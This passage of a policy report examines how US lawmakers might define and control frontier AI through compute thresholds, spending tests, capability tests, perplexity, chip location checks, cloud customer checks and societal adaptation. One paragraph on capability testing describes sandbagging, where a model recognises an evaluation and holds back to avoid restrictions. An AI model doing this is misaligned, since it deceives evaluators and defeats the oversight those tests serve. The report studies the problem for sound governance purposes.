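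Barnett recommends preparing now by tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, requiring location devices in new chips and steering small buyers towards rented computing power. These steps would cost far less than a halt. But renting would strengthen the large cloud companies, some of which also develop AI, and Barnett counts the growing influence of AI companies among the dangers. Barnett also admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, which is a reason to act early but leaves governments unable to tell how early, or whether they are already too late.

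### Unenforceable, unnecessary or dangerous?

One reader of MIRI's explanation of its treaty thresholds commented that superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. No government could enforce a ceiling that low, so the reader wanted a plan that didn't depend on a ceiling. The figure is a guess, but MIRI cannot rule it out, and MIRI already assumes that much more efficient methods exist when it argues for restricting research.

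Other critics think a halt is unnecessary because society can build defences or because AI can help solve its own safety problems, which is part of Anthropic's research plan. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks may be much cheaper than any defence, and that early AI systems may be neither capable nor trustworthy enough to do safety research. The first answer is weaker where a specific safeguard exists, such as DNA screening. The second raises a reasonable doubt about the plan but doesn't show that it would fail.

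Hooker's objection that compute is a poor measure of risk is also stronger against a ban than against thresholds that serve only as a first filter. Apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, a ban has no later stage at which a developer could show that a model is harmless. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

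Enforcement poses the most serious danger. As a last resort, the treaty allows members to sabotage or bomb data centres, including those in countries that never signed. Members promise not to retaliate for justified attacks, but that promise doesn't bind other countries. Attacks must be necessary and proportionate, and the council reviews them. Yet the treaty presumes that anyone who trains above the ceiling without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Each time better methods forced the ceiling down, that presumption would cover smaller and more ordinary projects, raising the risk of an attack on a harmless one.

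## What could replace a fixed compute number as the legal trigger?

Lawmakers could tie legal duties to a threshold that changes with the technology, to the size of the company, or to what a model can do in tests. Most changing thresholds and company-size thresholds continue to cover the leading developers but miss cheap copies. Capability tests can still identify a dangerous model after it becomes cheap to train, but they are slower and more expensive to apply.

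*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a separate legal category for the most advanced systems as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed. The dispute is over where the category begins. When developers improved models mainly by scaling up pre-training, regulators could use companies' resources to predict which ones were about to advance and roughly how far. Caputo (2025) argued that this period was ending, with serious consequences for rules that depend on it.

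### Scheduled reviews

The smallest change would be to keep the FLOP count and require someone to review it. How quickly the number then changes depends on who must approve a new one. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that also uses a compute test, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the proposal would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

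The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would let a Commerce Department official change the numbers by regulation. The official would review them at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

But the official could only raise the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act directs the official to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", although better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. The official could therefore find that dangerous models fall below the threshold and have no power to cover them. The restriction presumably reassures small companies that the law will not expand to include them unless Congress votes for it.

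Reviews also give companies regular chances to lobby, and officials may rely too heavily on industry forecasts, as they did with the supercomputer limit in 2002.

### A share of the largest run

A relative threshold would change without a review. For example, the law could cover any training run that uses at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. The largest run now uses about 10^27 FLOP, and that figure has grown roughly 1.6× a year since Grok-3. The table compares this threshold with the compute needed to match today's best model, assuming that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, which is Ho's best guess.

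| Years from now | Largest run (FLOP) | Threshold, one-tenth of it | Compute needed to match today's best model | Is a matching model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^27 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 10^26 | No |
| 2 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 10^25 | No |
| 3 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 10^24 | No |

After three years the law still covers the leaders, but a developer could match today's best model with about a four-hundredth of the compute that triggers it. If *f* is the fraction in the rule, *g* the yearly fall in the compute needed and *s* the yearly growth of the largest run, today's best ability drops below the threshold after

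t = ln(1/f) / ln(gs)

That is about 10 months in this example, or 18 months if the compute needed falls only 3× a year. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would last 12 and 25 months respectively, so the relative threshold stops covering an old ability sooner. Setting the relative threshold at a hundredth of the largest run would double the time but cover many more developers.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would keep the regulator's workload manageable, since few developers are ever within a factor of ten of the leader. But one company's run would set the threshold for everyone. Grok 4's run, which was probably wasteful, would have set it at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about twelve times the compute used for the comparable DeepSeek-V3.2. A regulator could reduce the effect of one wasteful run by basing the threshold on, for example, the fifth-largest run. It would also need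 confidential reports from the leading developers, who rarely publish their training compute, and would have to announce the threshold in advance so that other developers could plan.

### Effective compute

A threshold set in effective compute would keep covering a given capability as algorithms improve, because effective compute counts algorithmic gains as well as FLOP. This has the same effect as dividing an ordinary FLOP threshold by *g* every year, where *g* is the yearly factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows.

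The difficulty is agreeing on *g*. Ho's 80 percent interval runs from 2× to 50× a year. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the threshold after three years would be 1.25 × 10^25 at 2× a year and 8 × 10^20 at 50×, a difference of more than 15,000×. Companies would argue for the higher threshold and safety groups for a much lower one, and neither could prove the other wrong. Even at 10× a year, the threshold would fall to 10^23, which hundreds of models had already passed by 2025.

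One average rate would also treat companies unfairly, because some use compute far more efficiently than others. Effective compute works better inside a single company, which can compare its new methods with its old ones by experiment. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required new tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute. A law could require the same of companies it already covers, but it would need another way to decide which companies to cover.

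### Tests of the company

Ball, who criticised compute thresholds in 2024, proposed an alternative with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. The trigger would be a fact about the company, such as its spending on AI research.

Duties on the whole company fit the way laboratories now work. Laboratories divide their computing power among experiments, several stages of training and serving customers, so no single run shows how advanced a company is. Company-wide duties can also cover harm from a model used only internally and the theft of a model before launch.

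The FRONTIER Act scales a developer's duties with its revenue and AI development spending. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess its safety practices. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

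Representative Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill would cover only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leave start-ups alone (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

A company can't easily get around the spending test without falling behind its competitors. The bill counts spending however the company records it, and the three-year period prevents a company from escaping the test by cutting its budget for a few months. The bill also counts spending by affiliates. But read literally, its definition of an affiliate requires control "through an intermediary", which might leave out a subsidiary the company owns directly. Contractors and partners that the company doesn't control are a larger gap.

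Revenue is a weaker test than spending, because a laboratory that spent $2 billion on a secret model but sold nothing would not count as large under the bill. A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would apply a $50 million revenue test to every frontier developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with state laws, which use revenue only to identify large developers. Under the draft, a laboratory without customers could avoid even the basic duties.

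The main objection to company tests is that small firms can also build dangerous models. Zhipu, for example, trained GLM-5.3 with far less money than Anthropic has. A firm that distils a stronger model may need even less, and a company too small to meet any of these tests could build a specialised biology model.

Falling costs make this worse because a given ability drops below a dollar limit sooner than below a FLOP limit. Each dollar buys more computing every year, and better methods reduce the computing needed. At Ho's rate and with cheaper hardware, an ability that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $4.4 million after two years. A company could then stay well under the $1 billion test even with its other expenses added. The FRONTIER Act allows the test to be adjusted for inflation, which would raise it further above these companies' spending.

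Another option is to count all the computing power a company uses for AI development, whether it owns or rents the chips. Unlike a count for one training run, this includes experiments and the computation that improves a model after pre-training. A fixed limit would catch more companies every year as chips got cheaper, so a share of world capacity would work better. In mid-2026, 0.1 percent of world AI capacity equaled about 44,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, these could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over two months.

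Companies could try to hide their total by renting from many suppliers under different names, so the regulator would need reports from cloud providers as well as developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that S.B. 1047, California's failed 2024 bill, placed duties on both. The state's current law covers only developers.

### Tests of what a model can do

A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking into a defended network without help. It covers small and large firms alike, regardless of how much compute they used. The Center for Data Innovation recommends that Congress direct CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to develop a definition based on the abilities relevant to the risks and update it as technology changes.

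Running such a test can be cheap. One long attempt at a simulated network attack costs roughly $85 with a leading model. But a few attempts may miss a dangerous model. Suppose that a model succeeds one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did. The chance that it fails every one of *n* attempts is

P = 0.9^n

The chance of missing the ability is 35 percent after ten attempts. A tester who wants to bring it below 5 percent needs 29 attempts, which cost about $2,500. Paying specialists to design realistic tests, keep them secret and judge the answers costs more. A regulator would therefore still need a first filter, such as compute.

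A government that makes tests compulsory also needs enough staff to carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires CAISI to test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish tests on time. Without a deadline, a staff shortage would delay harmless models as well.

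Tests also come late because they require at least a partly trained model, which employees may already be using or thieves may already have copied. Testing at intervals during training reduces the delay. A single test before release is still not enough, because the model's abilities can increase later when users give it new tools or more computing power for each answer.

Developers have an incentive to make a model look weak if a high score brings new duties. They could give the tester a poorly configured version or train the model to fail on recognisable test questions. A model that recognises a test and expects a good result to bring restrictions could also hold back without any instruction from the developer, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models had become better at telling tests from real use.

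Testers can make this harder by using private questions and realistic tasks. They can also train the model briefly on the task, which often reveals a hidden ability, but this training requires much deeper access than sending the model questions. A suspiciously low score could justify demanding that access, though testers might not notice every case.

Companies also need to know in advance what the law means by a dangerous capability, and a FLOP count is much easier to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years later. If Congress leaves the definition to an agency, companies may challenge the agency's definition, because American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law and expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of major economic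 importance. A law that expressly gives an agency the power to choose and update the tests would be safer from such challenges than one that only mentions dangerous capabilities.

A trigger based on what a model can do has an advantage over one based on compute, because a well-chosen ability stays dangerous however little it costs to train. But tests for that ability become less useful as their questions leak into training data or new models master them. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would have to explain how their methods will stay current, and could lose their licences if the methods became obsolete. More models will also meet the trigger as costs fall, so regulators would have more developers to supervise, including some who publish their weights abroad.

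### Perplexity

A single number that describes the finished model would avoid some of these difficulties. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the measure they suggested, perplexity, came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They proposed an agreement among companies, but a law could use the same measure.

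Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability *pᵢ* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The quantity inside the brackets is the average loss that scaling laws describe, so a developer can estimate a model's perplexity before training it. Measuring it afterwards takes one pass through the test passage, which is far less work than running a set of capability tests.

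A perplexity threshold also still works when training methods become more efficient. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model's perplexity is unchanged, so it stays on the same side of the limit. A FLOP threshold could miss the same model because its training compute has fallen.

Kaplan, of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan's example was three Claude Sonnet models that had almost the same loss even though their capabilities differed. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can add ability without improving the prediction of ordinary text. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the Sonnet results support the objection, and Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate.

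Kaplan also objected that the measure is easy to game. One reason is that perplexity depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,000. The first divides the passage into 1,250 tokens, so its average loss per token is 1.6 and its perplexity is about 5.0. The second uses 1,000 longer tokens, so its average loss is 2.0 and its perplexity is about 7.4, which makes it appear weaker. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but a developer could still train a model to do badly on passages that resemble the test.

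Perplexity also has no obvious point at which a model exceeds human ability. Language models have long predicted text better than people, even when they could do very few human jobs. Perplexity could be a useful extra warning that a developer's pre-training has improved, but it would be a poor sole trigger because developers can make large gains that barely change it.

### Who the bills in Congress would cover

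*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power over frontier AI. None had become law by early December.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act combines a compute threshold with revenue and spending tests. The tests apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company could therefore spend $20 billion in three years and have no obligations under the bill if each of its models stayed below 10^26 operations.

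Even a very large developer would not have to apply its risk framework to models below the bill's compute threshold. Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were below that threshold, so the bill could miss advanced models from a company it otherwise covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would avoid this by dropping the test of individual models. Congress could achieve much the same result by covering companies based on either their spending or their training compute, and applying the duties to all their advanced models.

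Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". A model's abilities can remain dangerous after several newer models have surpassed them, so lawmakers will have to decide which of the two criteria matters more when they define the models covered. Wrongly including a harmless model would also have more serious consequences than under the FRONTIER Act, because its developer would have to wait for a licence to release it.

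The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Jacobs's office, the sponsors promise rules that can adapt as technology changes for "frontier models", but give no size or spending threshold for identifying those models.

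The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit the growth of a model's capabilities or the "inputs" to its development. A limit on capabilities would need an agreed measure, so the dispute over perplexity is relevant here. A limit on inputs could be a compute cap, which would have the same weaknesses as other compute caps. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the bills but criticise the 18-month delay before most of its measures would start. At Ho's rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 32-fold in that time, so any fixed compute number in the final law would be out of date by the time it took effect.

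The table compares the possible triggers, including the fixed number that they would replace.

| Trigger | Cost to apply | When it can apply | Resistance to gaming | Effect of falling costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute number with reviews | Low | Before training | Moderate; distillation and later improvements can avoid it | Misses old abilities unless lowered; covers more developers unless raised |
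| Share of the largest run | Low if leaders report their compute | Before training | Moderate; one wasteful or secret run can distort it | Follows the leaders but misses old abilities sooner |
| Effective compute | Moderate | Before training | Weak while the efficiency rate is in dispute | Keeps covering old abilities, but from more and more developers |
| Revenue and spending | Low | Before training, once the company is large enough | Strong for spending, weaker for revenue | Follows the leaders but misses cheap copies |
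| Total computing power | Moderate | Before training | Moderate; companies can divide their rentals | A fixed limit covers more firms; a share of world capacity follows the leaders |
| Capability tests | High | During or after training | Weak without deep access to the model | Lasts if testers update the tests, but the workload grows |
| Perplexity | Low | Estimated before training, measured during or after | Weak | Survives cheaper pre-training but misses later gains |

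## Where else could controls be placed when computing power no longer limits access?

Even with a good legal trigger to identify the models that need attention, a government must decide where to apply controls. It can require checks in chips, ask cloud companies to monitor their customers, control who may use a finished model, or protect the targets that a misused model would attack. Controls on chips, cloud companies and developers work best while dangerous abilities need many chips or stay on a few companies' servers. Protecting the targets still works when neither condition holds, but it takes longer.

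### Checking where a chip is

Export rules depend on chips staying with their approved buyers. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about five times as many as the gap in Malaysia's trade records could explain. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and someone can divert it at each sale.

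A ping-based location check could help officials notice. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* in kilometres is at most

d = 300 × t / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can also delay it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS is a poor substitute because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

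Estimates of the cost of verifying chip locations differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's September 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". In the report's simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location pings did. The report still recommends sending inspectors to follow up leads, and it warns that location checks have significant shortcomings.

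One shortcoming is that someone who holds the chip may be able to extract its secret key. A cheap computer near the server could then use the key to answer for a chip that is really in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

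### What Congress may require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees to run it, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed for the annual defence bill, would give the department a year from enactment to require a way of verifying that exported data-centre AI chips had not gone on to a forbidden destination. Companies could use inspections, signed statements from trusted firms, pings or another method the department accepts. The amendment doesn't direct the department to require off-switches or hardware changes.

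On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed for three such bills. Congress had not yet released the final text, which may differ from the June amendment.

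The chip industry's trade association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it already offers a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

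The law would mostly not cover chips already abroad. Under the June text, the requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip that stays with its current owner needs no check. A smuggler who already has chips in China has no reason to report them.

Location checks also can't stop a capable laboratory from reproducing older abilities. If they had stopped nine out of ten of those 450,000 smuggled chips, 45,000 would still have reached China. At Ho's best guess for the rate of improvement, better methods would make up for that tenfold loss within a year.

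### Chips that enforce rules

A location check doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. Engineers have proposed devices that would record this or stop forbidden work. The table draws on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use.

| Device or method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location check | Chips with suitable security features | A network of servers and protection against key theft |
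| Counter for operations | Counters meant for debugging | Protection against tampering by the owner |
| Proof of what a chip has run | Secure processing on single chips | Support for large training clusters |
| Licence that expires and disables the chip | Detailed designs | A working prototype |
| Approval of each large run by several governments | The idea | A design for sharing the keys and settling disputes |

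In one design, thousands of small security blocks control essential parts of the chip. Each block allows a limited amount of computation, after which the chip stops working properly unless a regulator sends a new digital licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case. The processor checks everything that enters or leaves the chip. It could certify how much computation a developer used, or block work that broke an agreed rule. Opening the case would erase the processor's secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

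Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such devices, and it would take about four more years for enough of them to be in use. In the shortest case, five and a half years, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 420-fold at a rate of 3× a year and more than 300,000-fold at 10×. Neither rate is certain to last that long, but even at the lower one, the devices would come too late to limit access to today's abilities. They could still control the largest training runs of the 2030s.

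Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge in *Part III* of a series on these guarantees that someone could stockpile chips made without the device. If world AI capacity keeps growing 3.3× a year, the older chips will make up only about 3 percent of that capacity after three years, too little to compete at the frontier. But if methods improve 10× a year over the same period, each old chip could do work that once took a thousand.

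Cheaper abilities also make tampering harder to catch. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing a random one in every thousand devices. If an attacker has compromised *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

P = 1 − 0.999^n

That is 63 percent for 1,000 compromised devices, but under 10 percent for 100. As fewer chips suffice for a dangerous task, an attacker needs to compromise fewer devices, and stealing a protected model might require compromising only one.

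An off-switch also gives power to whoever controls it. Few governments would want their hospitals or armed forces to depend on chips that the US government could disable. Designers have suggested requiring several countries to agree before anyone disables a chip, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Some critics would rather monitor buyers than track chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that Congress should focus on who acquires advanced chips and how they use them, through stricter customer checks, oversight of resellers and monitoring of cloud services. Much of this is possible with the usage records that cloud companies already keep.

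A "know your customer" rule, modelled on banking, would require cloud companies to verify who a customer is, who owns the business and what it wants the computing for. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, required American providers to verify foreign customers' identities. A provider could also add up a customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data, and warn officials as the total approached a legal threshold.

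Providers can often recognise AI training from outside. Software that measured power use, network traffic and chip activity identified it with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody in those tests was trying to hide the training, and the software is less accurate when a customer divides the work among providers. Customers can also move to a country with looser rules or use their own machines.

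These checks become less useful as training requires less computing power. On H100s running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or nearly 10,000 chips for a month. Few customers rent that many. At Ho's rate, an equally capable model two years later would need about 100 chips for a month, a normal order for a university or start-up.

Running a finished model takes even less computing power. Two servers with sixteen H100s between them can hold one of the largest open-weight models, and the world's AI capacity in mid-2026 equaled about 2.75 million such clusters. A provider can ask every customer for identification but can't investigate what each one does with two servers, so identity checks would mainly help the police after an attack.

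### Controlling access to a hosted model

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can control each use. It can open the model to a few customers first, check who they are, block dangerous requests and close accounts. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, which gave them about five months before an open-weight model showed comparable hacking abilities.

*Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to govern models in use and finds that 15 already have a commercial basis. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement, although a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven mechanisms they both assessed. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Someone with a copy of the model can also remove its built-in safeguards by training it further.

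Monitoring requests has its own drawbacks. A training run is one large project by an identifiable customer, while a popular model receives a constant stream of requests, many of them from other software. Screening these requests for danger means examining what people ask, which intrudes on their privacy much more than counting chip-hours. Even with screening, a patient attacker can spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests and several accounts.

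### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

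The framework was reportedly almost final in late July, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that it was still unclear how reviews would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether participation was really voluntary. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Deciding case by case avoids the problem of an outdated threshold, because officials can act on a dangerous ability however little compute produced it. But without published criteria, developers can't plan, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating companies equally.

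Export law was also used against software in the 1990s, when controls on encryption failed partly because people could copy programs freely. Nobody could have withdrawn PGP in 1992, for example. A hosted model is easier to withdraw because customers receive its answers but never the file that produces them, so the company can cut everyone off at once. Anthropic's two models were out of use for 19 days.

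This reply is convincing for models that stay on American companies' servers, but not for stolen or published weights, which nobody can recall. Customers can also switch suppliers, as they did with encryption. The best open-weight models are three to eight months behind, so withdrawing a hosted model delays access to its abilities by at most eight months.

Early government access is most useful as a warning. If officials see a model 30 days before its release and an open-weight equivalent follows three to eight months after release, defenders could have four to nine months to prepare. Defenders get the extra month only if officials recognise the danger and warn them.

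### The case for adapting

Some protections work whatever model an attacker used. A DNA company can refuse a dangerous order without knowing whether AI designed it, and no attacker can exploit a flaw that has been repaired. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that governments should put more effort into such measures. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent. They argue that controls on developers become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that these controls block good uses as well as bad ones.

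"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. If criminals used AI for ransomware attacks on hospitals, for example, prosecuting them would help avoid attacks, repairing the hospitals' software would defend against them, and good backups would remedy the damage. None of these measures depends on how much the attackers' model cost to train.

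In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) argues that as costs fall, governments should use the "adaptation buffer" to prepare instead of trying indefinitely to stop the spread of AI capabilities. This buffer is much the same as Pilz and colleagues' "critical period".

The strategy depends on noticing the ability early and having defences ready in time. Under this strategy, compute controls that only delay imitators are still worthwhile if defenders use the delay.

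### Software repair in 2026

Software flaws severely tested this strategy in 2026. Defenders had early warning and received the best tools first, and everyone agreed that the remedy was to find and repair the flaws. But defenders found flaws much faster than they could repair them.

By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, November 2026, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the people responsible for the software (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). About 4 percent were therefore marked as fixed, although the ledger may not yet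 include some repairs. Clearing the whole list within a six-month buffer would take about 28 repairs a day.

Large companies managed better. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Volunteers who maintain free software don't have Microsoft's staff. A published fix protects only the users who install it, and until they do, it can show attackers where the flaw is, as happened with GLM-5.3 and Firefox.

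Hurried repairs can cause new failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence blamed a hurried repair for a November outage at the National Security Agency. Organisations that run hospitals or power stations therefore have good reason to test a repair before installing it, but testing uses up more of the buffer.

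Despite the backlog, attackers continued to exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, so most unrepaired flaws had not led to an attack. But with twice as many flaws, the same percentage means twice as many are exploited, and defenders can't know in advance which ones attackers will choose. The head start helped, but it would have helped more if governments and companies had paid for repair staff and automatic updates before the number of reports surged.

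In cybersecurity, falling costs help defenders as well as attackers. A small firm can use a cheap model to check its own code, and AI can write many of the repairs. People still have to test and install them, especially on old equipment that the maker no longer supports.

### Which controls could stand alone?

Location checks and rule-enforcing chips can't work alone because they only help enforce a limit set elsewhere. Customer checks at cloud companies could exist without export rules or training thresholds, but they reliably identify dangerous projects only while those projects are large. All three are therefore best used as additions to compute controls, and are most useful against rivals who need large amounts of computing power.

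Controls on a company's hosted model can limit its misuse without a compute rule for as long as no comparable model is available for download. Governments could extend that period by persuading developers in several countries to test models before publishing their weights, but one developer's refusal would be enough to end it.

DNA screening, software repair and backups could continue even if every compute control disappeared, but they don't cover every danger. When a model deceives someone through persuasion, there is no supplier or software company in between that could stop it. For military rivalry between countries, limits on chips remain more useful than adaptation, because a country can't undo a rival's advantage by repairing its own systems.

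Where such defences are possible, they often take longer to build than an ability takes to spread. The American DNA policy of November 2026 takes full effect about eleven months after its announcement, longer than the measured lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. A biological ability that appeared in a closed model on the day of the announcement could therefore be free to download before the new checks were fully in place, so staged release and chip controls would still be useful for delaying its spread.
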